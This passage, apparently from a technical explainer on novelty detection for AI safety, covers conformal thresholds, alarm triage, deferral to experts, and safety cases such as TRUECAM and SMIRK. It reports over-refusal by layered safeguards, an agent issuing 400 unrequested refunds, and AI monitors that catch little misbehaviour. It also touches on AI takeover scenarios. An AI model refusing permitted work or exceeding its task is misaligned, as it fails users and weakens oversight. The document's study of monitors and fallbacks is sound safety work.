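p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags an input x if its p-value p(x) is at most α, the intended false alarm rate. If three of 999 held-out examples score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 4/1,000, so the detector flags it at an α of 1%.

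The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This holds for any novelty score, even one that cannot separate novel inputs from familiar ones, because the argument depends only on how familiar inputs rank against each other.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out examples and the new familiar input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. A launch in a new country breaks it, as does an agent whose earlier actions change its later inputs. If a developer then counts the new users as "familiar", there is no guarantee about how many of them the detector will flag.

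Even when the assumption holds, the true false-alarm rate varies with the held-out sample, as it does for any threshold set on such examples. With 999 held-out examples, it will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The number of examples also limits how strict the threshold can be, because the lowest possible p-value with n examples is 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm limit of 0.001% needs at least 99,999 examples. The guarantee does not cover recall.

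### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

An operator with a fixed number of reviewers may care more about the share of alarms that are false. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits it to a chosen level q for a batch of m inputs:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
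3. Flag the k inputs with the lowest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

The conformal p-values in a batch are not independent, because they are all computed from the same held-out examples. Stephen Bates, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proved in 2021 that the procedure still limits the false discovery rate.

The limit can stop the detector from flagging anything. With a batch of 1,000 inputs, 999 held-out examples and a q of 10%, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and kq/m reaches 0.001 only when k is at least 10. The procedure therefore flags either at least ten inputs or none, so one very strange input among 999 ordinary ones will usually go unflagged. In the billion-input service, if the operator accepts that half of the alarms are false, catching 9,500 dangerous inputs requires p-values of about 0.00001 or less. The operator would need more than 100,000 held-out examples and a detector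 that scores the dangerous inputs as stranger than nearly all of those examples.

The procedure also counts every novel input as a true discovery, whether or not it is dangerous. Its guarantee can therefore hold even when reviewers spend most of their time on harmless novel inputs, just as most of the valid alarms on the children's ward called for no action.

### Combining several checks

In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute examines every input, and a check that uses more compute examines only the inputs that the detector flags. Suppose the second check also has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. The second check runs on about 1% of the billion inputs. It reduces the 10 million false alarms to 100,000 and keeps 9,025 of the 9,500 dangerous inputs that the first detector flagged, so about one in 12 of the remaining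 alarms is real.

The cascade's weak point is its assumption that the two checks are independent, because checks trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes. If the second check confirms half of the first one's false alarms, 5 million remain and only one in 555 alarms is real. A cascade also can't catch an out-of-distribution input that the first detector accepted.

*BACGUARD* uses fixed rules for 88% to 90% of its decisions to allow or block, which keeps the cost low. A language model handles the cases that no rule covers, mainly checks for leaked data and unfamiliar routes through the application. The rules stopped the attacks that were visible in the request, and the language model caught a case they missed, in which the application's reply leaked data.

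Some systems instead block an input if any one of several safeguards flags it. This catches more harm, but false alarms accumulate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often harmless prompts went unanswered. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 prompts. A guard model raised this to 26, and an instruction that primed the model to refuse raised it to 39. Fifty-six of the 100 prompts were refused by at least one of six safeguards, which did not include the guard model. On 400 prompts from an over-refusal benchmark, the figure was 88%, nearly all of it due to the priming instruction.

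Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies based on a waiting time. For example, suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and the detector flags 95% of an attacker's messages and 1% of anyone else's. The chance that a user is an attacker is about 0.1% after one flagged message, 8% after two in a row, and 90% after three.

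This calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. A harmless user who writes in Swahili may set off the detector with every message and look like an attacker. Waiting lets the first two messages through, so it suits questions better than irreversible actions.

### Ranking alarms by stakes

When reviewers can't check every alarm, they can rank alarms by multiplying the chance that each is real by the harm a mistake would do. Suppose one alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real and concerns the deletion of data worth $1 million. Another has a 1 in 20 chance and concerns a $50 refund. The expected losses are $1,000 and $2.50, so reviewers would check the deletion first, even though that alarm is probably false.

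The nurses in Philadelphia did something similar when they reached lethal heart rhythm alarms within about a minute. Hospital monitors help by ranking alarms as crisis, warning, advisory or silent message. The ranking works in a hospital because doctors already know which rhythms are lethal.

Ranking by stakes is less reliable for novel inputs, because estimating the harm requires some idea of what the system will do with them. It works better for actions, where an operator can list in advance the ones that are expensive or impossible to undo. But such a list still ranks each action separately, so the shop assistant that issued 400 unrequested refunds of $2.50 would have produced 400 alarms, all near the bottom of the queue.

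## What should a system do once an input is flagged?

A system that flags an input before acting on it has five main options.

| Response | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a warning | A translator marks its version of a contract as unreliable | A reader who can check the answer |
| Abstain | A classifier returns no diagnosis | Somebody else to handle the case, or no harm in leaving it |
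| Defer to a person | The classifier sends the case to a doctor | A doctor with the time and knowledge to decide |
| Take a fallback action | A car slows down and pulls over | An action that is safe in the present situation |
| Halt | An agent ends its task | A task that can stay unfinished |

The right response to a flagged input depends on how likely the system is to be wrong and on the drawbacks of the alternative to using its output. A novelty score is a rough guide to the system's errors, but it doesn't measure those drawbacks.

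### Answering only some of the cases

In selective prediction, a system answers when its score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. For example, Ren and colleagues' summarizer withheld its least promising summaries. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

Suppose a classifier reads 100 X-rays and makes 15 mistakes. The developer sorts the X-rays by score and starts with the lowest. The last column assumes that a wrong answer costs 10 units and a withheld one costs 1. (All the numbers are invented.)

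| Coverage | Mistakes | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0% | 80 |
| 40% | 1 | 2.5% | 70 |
| 60% | 3 | 5% | 70 |
| 80% | 7 | 8.8% | 90 |
| 100% | 15 | 15% | 150 |

If the score were unrelated to the mistakes, the risk would stay near 15% at every coverage. A perfect score would rank the 15 mistakes last, so the risk would be zero up to 85% coverage.

The cheapest policy is to answer whenever the chance of a mistake, multiplied by its cost, is less than the cost of abstaining. Here, that means answering when the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 10. The third group of 20 X-rays contains two mistakes, exactly 1 in 10, so answering on that group costs the same as abstaining, and the total cost is the same at 40% and 60% coverage.

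This rule depends on knowing the chance of a mistake, and novelty only approximates that chance, as the well-translated legal texts showed. Like any test score, the curve covers only the kinds of case in the test.

### Comparing the system with the expert

Selective prediction charges the same price for every withheld case, but a doctor reads some X-rays better than others. Learning to defer takes this into account by estimating both error rates for each input x. The system defers when

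P(system wrong | x) > P(expert wrong | x) + c,

where c is the cost of the expert's time, measured in mistakes. Suppose c is 0.03 and 1,000 X-rays fall into three kinds, again with invented numbers.

| Kind of X-ray | Number | System's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 2% | 5% | No |
| Faint signs | 200 | 20% | 18% | No |
| After lung surgery | 100 | 30% | 6% | Yes |

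The system alone would make 84 mistakes, and the doctor alone would make 77. If the system deferred only the post-surgery X-rays to the doctor, the two together would make 60. A selective predictor that abstained whenever its own error rate exceeded 10% would also send the doctor the faint X-rays, which would prevent four more mistakes but require the doctor to read 200 more X-rays.

Training such a system requires examples with both the right answer and the expert's decision. Developers can then give the classifier an extra output, "defer", and reward it for choosing that output on cases the expert gets right. The method is weakest on novel inputs. If the training examples include no post-surgery X-rays, the estimated error rates of both the classifier and the doctor on those X-rays are guesses, so a developer would still want a novelty detector to catch them first. The doctor's error rate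 may also rise when the queue contains only difficult cases or is too long to read carefully.

### Cancer classifiers that can decline

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) describes a system trained on 7,788 prostate biopsies that can flag a case as unreliable instead of giving a definite answer. With that option, 1 in 794 of its cancer diagnoses was wrong. Without it, the system made 14 errors (2%). On atypical prostate tissue, the study reports that errors fell from 44 (25%) to 3 (2%), but the system flagged 143 cases (80%), so a pathologist would still have to read four in five. The 2% is a share of all cases, including the flagged ones. If all three errors came from the roughly 36 unflagged cases, about one in 12 definite answers was wrong.

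Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, combined this kind of abstention with novelty detection. Their system, TRUECAM, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026. It wraps around a classifier that looks at microscope slides of lung tumours and chooses between two types, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. It has three parts:

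1. A modified network. Limits on the network's weights stop it from giving very different images nearly the same features, and its new output layer becomes less certain far from the training data.
2. A filter, which discards the pieces of a slide that don't point to either type. It removed two-thirds of the training pieces.
3. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one.

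The developers hold out 100 patients and score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the patient's true type. A new patient gets a set of possible diagnoses, which should contain the true type 95% of the time. To meet that target, the developers set the threshold at the 96th lowest score and include every type for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a type needs a probability of at least 0.3, so a patient with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one diagnosis. A patient with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both, which counts as abstaining.

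The set is guaranteed to contain the true type for at least 95% of patients on average, provided that the new patients are exchangeable with the held-out ones. Vanderbilt Health, where several of the researchers work, announced this as "customizable accuracy guarantees", but it does not limit errors among the definite answers to 5%, because a set with both types in it always counts as correct. If 60 of 100 patients got both types, the guarantee would still allow five errors among the other 40, which would make 12.5% of the definite answers wrong.

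TRUECAM did better than that in practice. On 89 test patients, the original classifier made 14 errors. With TRUECAM it made fewer than four and abstained on about 15 patients. The first two parts alone raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%, which would have left roughly nine errors. Abstention therefore removed about five errors, and around ten of the patients it passed to a pathologist would have received the right answer anyway.

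The researchers tested novelty detection on 218 slides of normal tissue taken from near lung tumours, for which both diagnoses are wrong. When they mixed these equally with cancer slides and turned the detector off, 47.7% of the prediction sets were right. The 95% guarantee covers only the cancer slides, which were half the total, so it implies about 47.5%. With the detector set to catch 98% of the normal slides, the figure rose to 93.1%, but the detector also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. An earlier version of the study, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used 698 slides of other cancers as the novel inputs. When the detector caught 99% of those, it also rejected 39% of the lung cancers.

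TRUECAM also makes its sets larger to allow for novel slides that the detector misses. This kept the share of correct sets close to 95% in tests with different proportions of novel slides. But the adjustment relies on a sample that contains novel slides, so it may not work for kinds of novel slides missing from that sample. Zhang and colleagues have not tried TRUECAM with pathologists at work, so their results don't show how well or how quickly people handle the cases it refuses.

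### Agents that ask for help

A refused slide can wait, but an agent is often in the middle of a task. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research agenda for this case. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase there. Its training is equally compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so no analysis of the old data can settle which is right. Training can't cover every situation, and people can't watch every robot all the time. He therefore wants agents to detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously, by asking for help or by taking a safe fallback action until help comes.

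Plaut accepts that an agent with bad aims might avoid asking. He says he intends the approach for use in training, to produce agents that are unsure what their objective is and so have a reason to ask, and not as a monitor for catching agents with bad aims.

His group has tested parts of the agenda. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it succeeded about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level, and compared its score with how often it asked for help. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked at random, with a fixed chance at every step. More elaborate novelty detectors, including an ensemble, did no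 better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

The random rule probably worked because an agent that is still playing after many steps has usually missed the coin. Plaut points out that this rule depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the wall killed the agent, help would come too late.

A second project tested whether a language model's probabilities can help decide when to abstain, using 15 models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models fine-tuned for chat, the top probability did not match how often the answer was right, but it was still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the difference was clearer in more capable models. This difference is enough for selective prediction. For example, a model that always reports 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong is badly calibrated, but abstaining below 0.85 would remove every error.

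The third project gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, and another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them to quit whenever they could not rule out bad consequences, or lacked the information to act carefully, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut notes that any instruction to be careful might have had a similar effect, which the study did not test.

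### What a guarantee against catastrophe needs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that has to learn without ever making an irreparable mistake. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. Over 1,000 steps, the agent has a 37% chance of survival if each probability is 0.999, and a 99% chance if each is 0.99999.

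The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The researchers wanted the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks on a smaller and smaller share of steps. The agent never learns what μ was, so it needs some way to apply old advice to new inputs. They call their assumption local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where π(x) is the mentor's action for x, and L is a constant. If L is 0.01 and the agent borrows advice from a situation 2 units away, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most 2 percentage points.

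Local generalization is not enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. In the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Roughly, this is because there is always another region of inputs where the agent must either ask or guess.

The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an ordinary learner could learn when mistakes are harmless. A finite VC dimension is enough if no opponent picks the exact inputs. A finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent can force on a learner, is enough without that condition. The agent that achieves the guarantee mostly runs a standard learning algorithm and asks the mentor for help when its situation is too far from any it has had advice on. Unlike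 a learner trained with DAgger, it asks before it acts.

Plaut and colleagues judge the agent by comparing it with its mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor will be about as careless. The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

A further result from his group doesn't require a mentor. The agent can follow its trained policy, which may earn or lose any amount, or abstain for a reward of zero. The policy must do well in fully familiar situations, and its reward must change gradually with distance from them. For example, if the reward is 1 in a familiar situation and falls by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the policy can't lose anything within 2 units and can lose at most 0.5 at 3 units. The agent can therefore try the policy in slightly unfamiliar situations, stop using it in areas where it does badly, and abstain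 farther out. The proof requires each situation to be an independent draw from one unchanging source, so it doesn't cover self-induced shift. It also requires that abstaining is always safe.

### A detector joined to a fallback

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured how much novelty detection improves the safety of a whole system. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 runs. They then changed the task in five ways, ran each version 100 times, and counted a run as critical if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table. The fallback was to stop the arm.

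They replayed every critical run and switched to the fallback earlier and earlier until it prevented the fall. This showed how many falls stopping could prevent and how early an alarm had to come. The last two columns give results for whichever of three detectors caught the largest share of falls in time. The false alarm rate is the share of that detector's alarms where no intervention was needed.

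| Change | Critical runs | Preventable by stopping | Warning needed (average steps) | Caught in time | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger box | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 92% | 86% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 32% | 100% |

The detectors did well on AUROC, the usual measure, averaging about 0.90 at telling changed runs from normal ones, and two of them reached 0.98 on the moving box. But an alarm can be correct about the change and still come too late for stopping to help. Many runs also went well despite the change, so most of the alarms in them were needless. Even with perfect warning, stopping could have prevented only 151 of the 198 critical runs. Haider and colleagues conclude that novelty detection is useless without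 a fallback that can keep the system safe.

### When there is no neutral pause

The moving box shows most clearly that stopping can be unsafe. The box keeps sliding when the arm stops, so in 41 of 68 runs stopping could not prevent a fall. A car in traffic has the same problem, because the vehicles behind it don't stop when it does. A surgical robot can stop harmlessly before the first incision, but after that the patient keeps bleeding while the robot is stopped.

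False alarms make this worse, because each one triggers the fallback and its risks. Suppose that stopping on a motorway causes a crash once in 1,000 times, and that driving on after a real alarm causes one in 10 times. Stopping is then safer only if more than 1% of alarms are real. If one alarm in 1,050 is real, as in the earlier billion-input example, a car that stops at every alarm crashes about ten times as often as one that ignores them all. A milder response, such as slowing down and leaving more room, is worth taking even when the alarm is much less likely to be real.

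Engineers can sometimes restructure a task so that the system can pause safely. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database and halts halfway. If it was moving the records one at a time, each database is missing half the customers, and the website fails for some customers whichever database it reads. If the agent instead copies everything first, leaves the old database running and switches the website over at the end, it can halt at any time before the switch without harm. The operator can then require a check, or a person's approval, just before the switch.

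The fallback also has to work in situations nobody tested. Pulling over requires a hard shoulder, and undoing a migration requires the old database to be intact. A developer who tests a fallback only under familiar conditions knows little about how it will behave when an input is flagged.

### Handing over to a person

People often can't take over in time. The simulated robot arm acts 25 times a second, so the 10 to 20 steps of warning it needed last less than a second. If a driver needs 10 seconds to understand the situation, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 280 metres before the driver is ready, and its software has to keep driving in the conditions that set off the alarm. Plaut's agenda has the agent act cautiously until help arrives, which again assumes that it has a cautious action to take. Handing over to a person is easier in pathology, because a slide doesn't change while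 it waits for review.

The person also needs enough information to decide what to do. A pathologist who receives a slide the system refused can start from the beginning, because the slide contains the whole case. But someone who takes over a half-finished migration needs to know which steps the agent has completed, which can be undone, what is still running, and how soon a delay will cause harm. An agent that has worked for hours may have left a record too long to read before then, so it should keep a short account of its state as it works.

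Even with enough time and information, the expert may not know the answer. Sometimes the expert has experience that the system lacks. Normal lung tissue was novel to the cancer classifier but is routine for any pathologist, and the CoinRun mentor had trained on levels with the coin in random places. But a new disease, or a failure in software that nobody has run before, may be as unfamiliar to the expert as to the system. The expert's error rate is then unknown, so learning to defer cannot compare it with the system's. Deferring can still help if the expert uses the time to find out more, by ordering another test or trying one small step that can be undone.

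## Can novelty detection take the place of testing novel situations?

Nobody can test an AI system in every situation it will meet. If a system always recognised an untested situation and switched to a safe fallback, its developer would not need to know how it would otherwise behave there. Novelty detection would then replace part of the testing, and the developer could concentrate on testing the situations the system is meant for.

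### The case for replacing tests

Even a narrow system faces too many situations to test. If ten features describe a road scene and each can take five values, there are almost ten million combinations, and the list of features may still leave out something important.

Other situations are too dangerous to stage. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a situation a "dangerous input" if it gives an AI a real chance to take control away from people. A developer can't safely test whether the AI would take that chance, because nobody could undo the result if it did. The developer can collect evidence only on safe inputs, and the AI's good behavior has to carry over to dangerous ones on the first try. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Some harmless situations can't be staged yet either, such as a world where somebody has cured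 cancer.

Recognising an unfamiliar situation is usually easier than handling it well. A pilot licensed only for visual flying doesn't need to be able to land in fog, but does need to notice it early enough to turn back. A good enough detector would give a machine the same early warning, and one detector could cover kinds of novelty that would otherwise each need their own tests.

Safety engineers already reason partly in this way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers of vehicles, robots and similar systems define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in that domain. The maker of a car for European roads, for example, doesn't have to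 prove that the car can read Chinese traffic signs. Because the argument doesn't apply outside the domain, something has to detect when the system leaves it, and Hodge and colleagues use OOD detection for this.

### What the argument needs

Replacing tests with a detector works only under four conditions:

1. The detector catches the novel inputs on which the system would fail.
2. The fallback is safe in the situations that set off the alarm.
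3. Alarms are rare enough that the system stays useful and people keep responding.
4. The tests show how the system behaves on the inputs that the detector accepts.

A short formula shows how many failures remain. Let π be the share of inputs that are novel and R the detector's recall. Let q_new and q_old be the system's failure rates on novel and familiar inputs. If the fallback never fails and false alarms are few, then

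remaining failure rate ≈ π(1 − R) · q_new + (1 − π) · q_old.

The first term covers novel inputs that the detector misses, and the second covers familiar inputs. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and the system fails on one in 100 novel inputs and one in a million familiar ones. The table gives the expected results for a million inputs.

| Detector | Novel inputs missed | Failures on novel inputs | Failures on familiar inputs | Total |
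|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 40% recall | 600 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 90% recall | 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100% recall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With 90% recall, the detector prevents nine of the eleven failures, which supports the case for substitution, but with 40% it prevents only four. The best monitor that Feng and colleagues built on their 9-billion-parameter model caught an average of 39% of the misbehaviour they had left out of its training.

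The formula assumes that the system fails equally often on the novel inputs the detector catches and those it misses. If the 100 novel inputs missed at 90% recall include all ten on which the system would fail, the detector prevents none of the failures. This could easily happen if the detector uses the system's own features. The developer therefore needs to know the detector's recall on the inputs that would cause failures, which a benchmark of novel inputs in general doesn't measure.

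An imperfect fallback can cancel the benefit of a detector. With 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, the detector flags about 10,900 inputs in a million, most of them familiar. If the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses, it adds one failure, bringing the total to about three. If it fails once in 1,000 uses, it adds about 11, bringing the total to 13, which is worse than having no detector.

The detector also doesn't prevent failures on the familiar inputs it accepts. A developer would need about three million familiar test inputs without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the system fails on at most one familiar input in a million. A novelty detector doesn't reduce that number, and the developer has to test the detector as well.

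### A braking system with a novelty monitor

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They deliberately kept its operational design domain small, with a single-lane country road in clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It works as follows:

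1. The radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the part of the image with the supposed pedestrian. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, the monitor rejects the object as novel.
4. A set of rules rejects absurd cases, such as flying pedestrians.
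5. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes.

The monitor is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. Its fallback is to do nothing and leave the decision to the driver, who controls the car throughout. The same fallback would be dangerous in a driverless car.

The monitor also runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so if fog prevents the network from finding one, the monitor can't warn that the car has left its design domain. An early version gave the autoencoder the whole camera image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But a simple object in the road changed the image too little for the autoencoder to reject it, so the developers switched to giving the autoencoder only the part around the supposed pedestrian.

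Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested it on images the developers had not used. The table compares the results with the project's limits.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
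| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as applied | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false detections without the monitor, but the network missed about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians with it. The total stayed within the limit of 7%. However, the system with the monitor doesn't meet the written requirement that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss. Borg and colleagues count this requirement as met because they apply a limit of 3% when they report the results.

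More than 90% of the added misses involved a single figure, a male construction worker. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The network recognised the construction worker in 67,555 images, and the monitor then rejected him as novel in 2,546 of those. SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a pedestrian rejected once stays rejected for the rest of the encounter.

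The monitor did not replace any of the other testing. Reviewers inspected the requirements, and the team checked whether the images covered the design domain. After the developers' internal tests and the independent ones, the team ran the whole system through 38 simulated scenarios, then repeated them with random changes of up to 10%. The team chose the 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations so that each pair of conditions, such as a distance and a walking speed, occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake for any of the simple shapes in the other 13.

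The team followed a method called AMLAS, which requires 34 separate pieces of documentation and evidence. Borg and colleagues conclude that the safety case for a machine-learning component is large even when the design domain is very restricted. The monitor made the safety case larger because it needed its own test objects and a record of where it fails. For example, the developers switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it couldn't reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at that range. Hodge and colleagues describe the same division of work for autonomous systems in general, with independent testers verifying the model before deployment and monitoring afterwards to check that the assumptions behind those tests still hold.

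### Who tests the detector?

SMIRK's developers tested their monitor on five shapes: a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. They used cylinders to set the threshold, and the monitor then rejected all the other shapes in the final tests. This is weak evidence that it would reject a deer or a plastic bag blowing across the road. To find out, the developers would have to add them to the simulator, and they could then test the pedestrian network on them directly.

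The same problem arises for any novelty detector that is supposed to replace testing. The developer needs evidence that it catches unforeseen kinds of novelty, but can test it only on kinds that someone has thought of. Adding a second detector to check whether the first is still within its tested regime would not solve the problem, because the second would need the same kind of evidence.

One reply is that a detector is much easier to test than a whole system. The tester only needs to know whether the input is novel, not what the right action is, and the system doesn't have to act. Developers can therefore test a detector on many situations that would be too dangerous for testing the whole system. For example, they can give a monitor a forged log in which an AI agent obtains the keys to a bank's payment system. But somebody still has to think of each situation, and a forged log may differ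 from a real one in ways that affect the detector.

Developers can also estimate recall on unforeseen kinds by leaving known kinds out of the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with seven kinds of misbehaviour. If the next kind were a random draw from the same source as those seven, the chance that the detector does worse on it than on any of them would be at most one in eight. With 19 kinds, the chance would be at most one in 20. However, a detector could do better than its worst result and still miss nearly every case, because the best monitor's lowest recall was under 1%. Unforeseen kinds are also not random draws. Everybody overlooked them, possibly because they resemble familiar inputs, and such inputs are harder to detect.

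Uncertainty about the detector's recall on unforeseen kinds of input can dominate the estimate of undetected failures. Suppose that a million inputs include 1,000 novel ones. Of these, 800 belong to known kinds, on which the system fails 1% of the time and the detector has a measured recall of 95%. The other 200 belong to unforeseen kinds, on which the system fails 10% of the time. The known kinds then contribute 0.4 undetected failures, and the familiar inputs contribute one. The unforeseen kinds contribute between zero and 20, depending on a recall that nobody can measure in advance.

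After deployment, an operator can estimate how many novel inputs the detector has missed by having people read a random sample of the inputs it accepted. In the example with 90% recall, about one accepted input in 9,900 is novel, so a reviewer would read roughly 10,000 to find one. This is practical for some services, and the estimate is fair if reviewers recognise novel inputs. But it doesn't cover kinds of novel input that haven't arrived yet, and it comes too late if the first miss is a disaster.

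Impossibility theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of novelty, and specialists don't claim to have one. In his safety engineering talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Thomas Dietterich (2025) calls AI methods for anomaly detection "mature" but also says that "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty."

### Failures on familiar inputs

Even a detector that flagged every novel input would not prevent failures on familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues give two examples with traffic signs. A rare sign may lie inside the design domain but appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a particular sign because of how the developers set up its training. A detector that uses the training images as its reference set could accept either sign, because both appear in those images.

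Testing is the natural remedy for failures on familiar inputs, because the developer can obtain such inputs. But it may take an impractical number of them to show that serious failures are rare enough. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway. Establishing this with 95% confidence by driving alone would take about 300 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a thousand lorries driving day and night.

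Developers therefore rely on the system behaving similarly on similar inputs, and a novelty detector relies on it too. If a detector accepts an input because it lies close to two tested ones, the test results apply only if the system does nothing strange in between. Dietterich proposes checking this directly. For two neighbouring training examples x₁ and x₂, the developer computes

max over α of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |,

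where f is the network and α runs from 0 to 1. This is the largest gap between the network's output and a straight line drawn between its outputs on the two examples.

Suppose a network decides how hard to brake, on a scale from 0 to 1. It returns 0.2 when an obstacle is 40 metres away and 0.6 at 20 metres, so a straight line between the two results gives 0.4 at 30 metres. If the network's output never differs from that line by more than 0.02 between 20 and 40 metres, the two tests are good evidence about that whole range. But if the network returns 0.05 at 30 metres, it differs from the line by 0.35 there. The car would hardly brake, although a detector that measures how far an input is from tested inputs would accept this one as familiar.

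Dietterich warns that existing ways of computing this gap may not work for large networks. The gap is also less informative for pictures and text, where a point halfway between two inputs is rarely an input the system would encounter.

### Disagreement about what is new

A detector and the system it protects can respond to different aspects of an input. SMIRK's final monitor, for example, raised a false alarm when it rejected a construction worker whom the network had recognised correctly. The early version, which used the whole image, let through simple objects that could make the network report a pedestrian. The second kind of disagreement is usually worse for safety, because the system fails without an alarm.

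A developer can make disagreement less likely by computing the novelty score from the system's own features. The detector then misses whatever the system ignores, as with the cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' small network. Running a separate detector as well catches some of these inputs but adds its own false alarms.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a deeper version of the problem, which he calls model splintering. People usually define an AI's goals and rules using rough concepts. When the AI moves to a more detailed picture of the world, one of those concepts may split into several, and the rule no longer settles what to do. Suppose a hospital tells its AI assistant to follow the wishes of an unconscious patient's closest relative. The rule works until a patient has two daughters who disagree, and "closest relative" could mean either the one who lives with the patient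 or the one who holds the legal authority.

That patient's record might not look unusual, so an ordinary novelty detector could accept it. The split may even occur without any new input, if the AI refines its own concepts. Armstrong would therefore watch for changes in the AI's concepts, which he considers good times for it to act conservatively or ask for human feedback. He treats detection as a matter of degree and as one part of working out how an old rule extends to a new case, whereas the argument for replacing tests only requires the system to detect a novel input and stop.

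Armstrong also separates two reasons why a rule might not cover a case. The hospital may have a clear policy that it failed to state, in which case asking the right person is enough. Or it may never have decided what it wants when relatives disagree, and then asking shows that the hospital still has to decide. His proposal is a framework for studying these transitions and doesn't yet include a detector that developers could test.

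### Tests that a system can recognise

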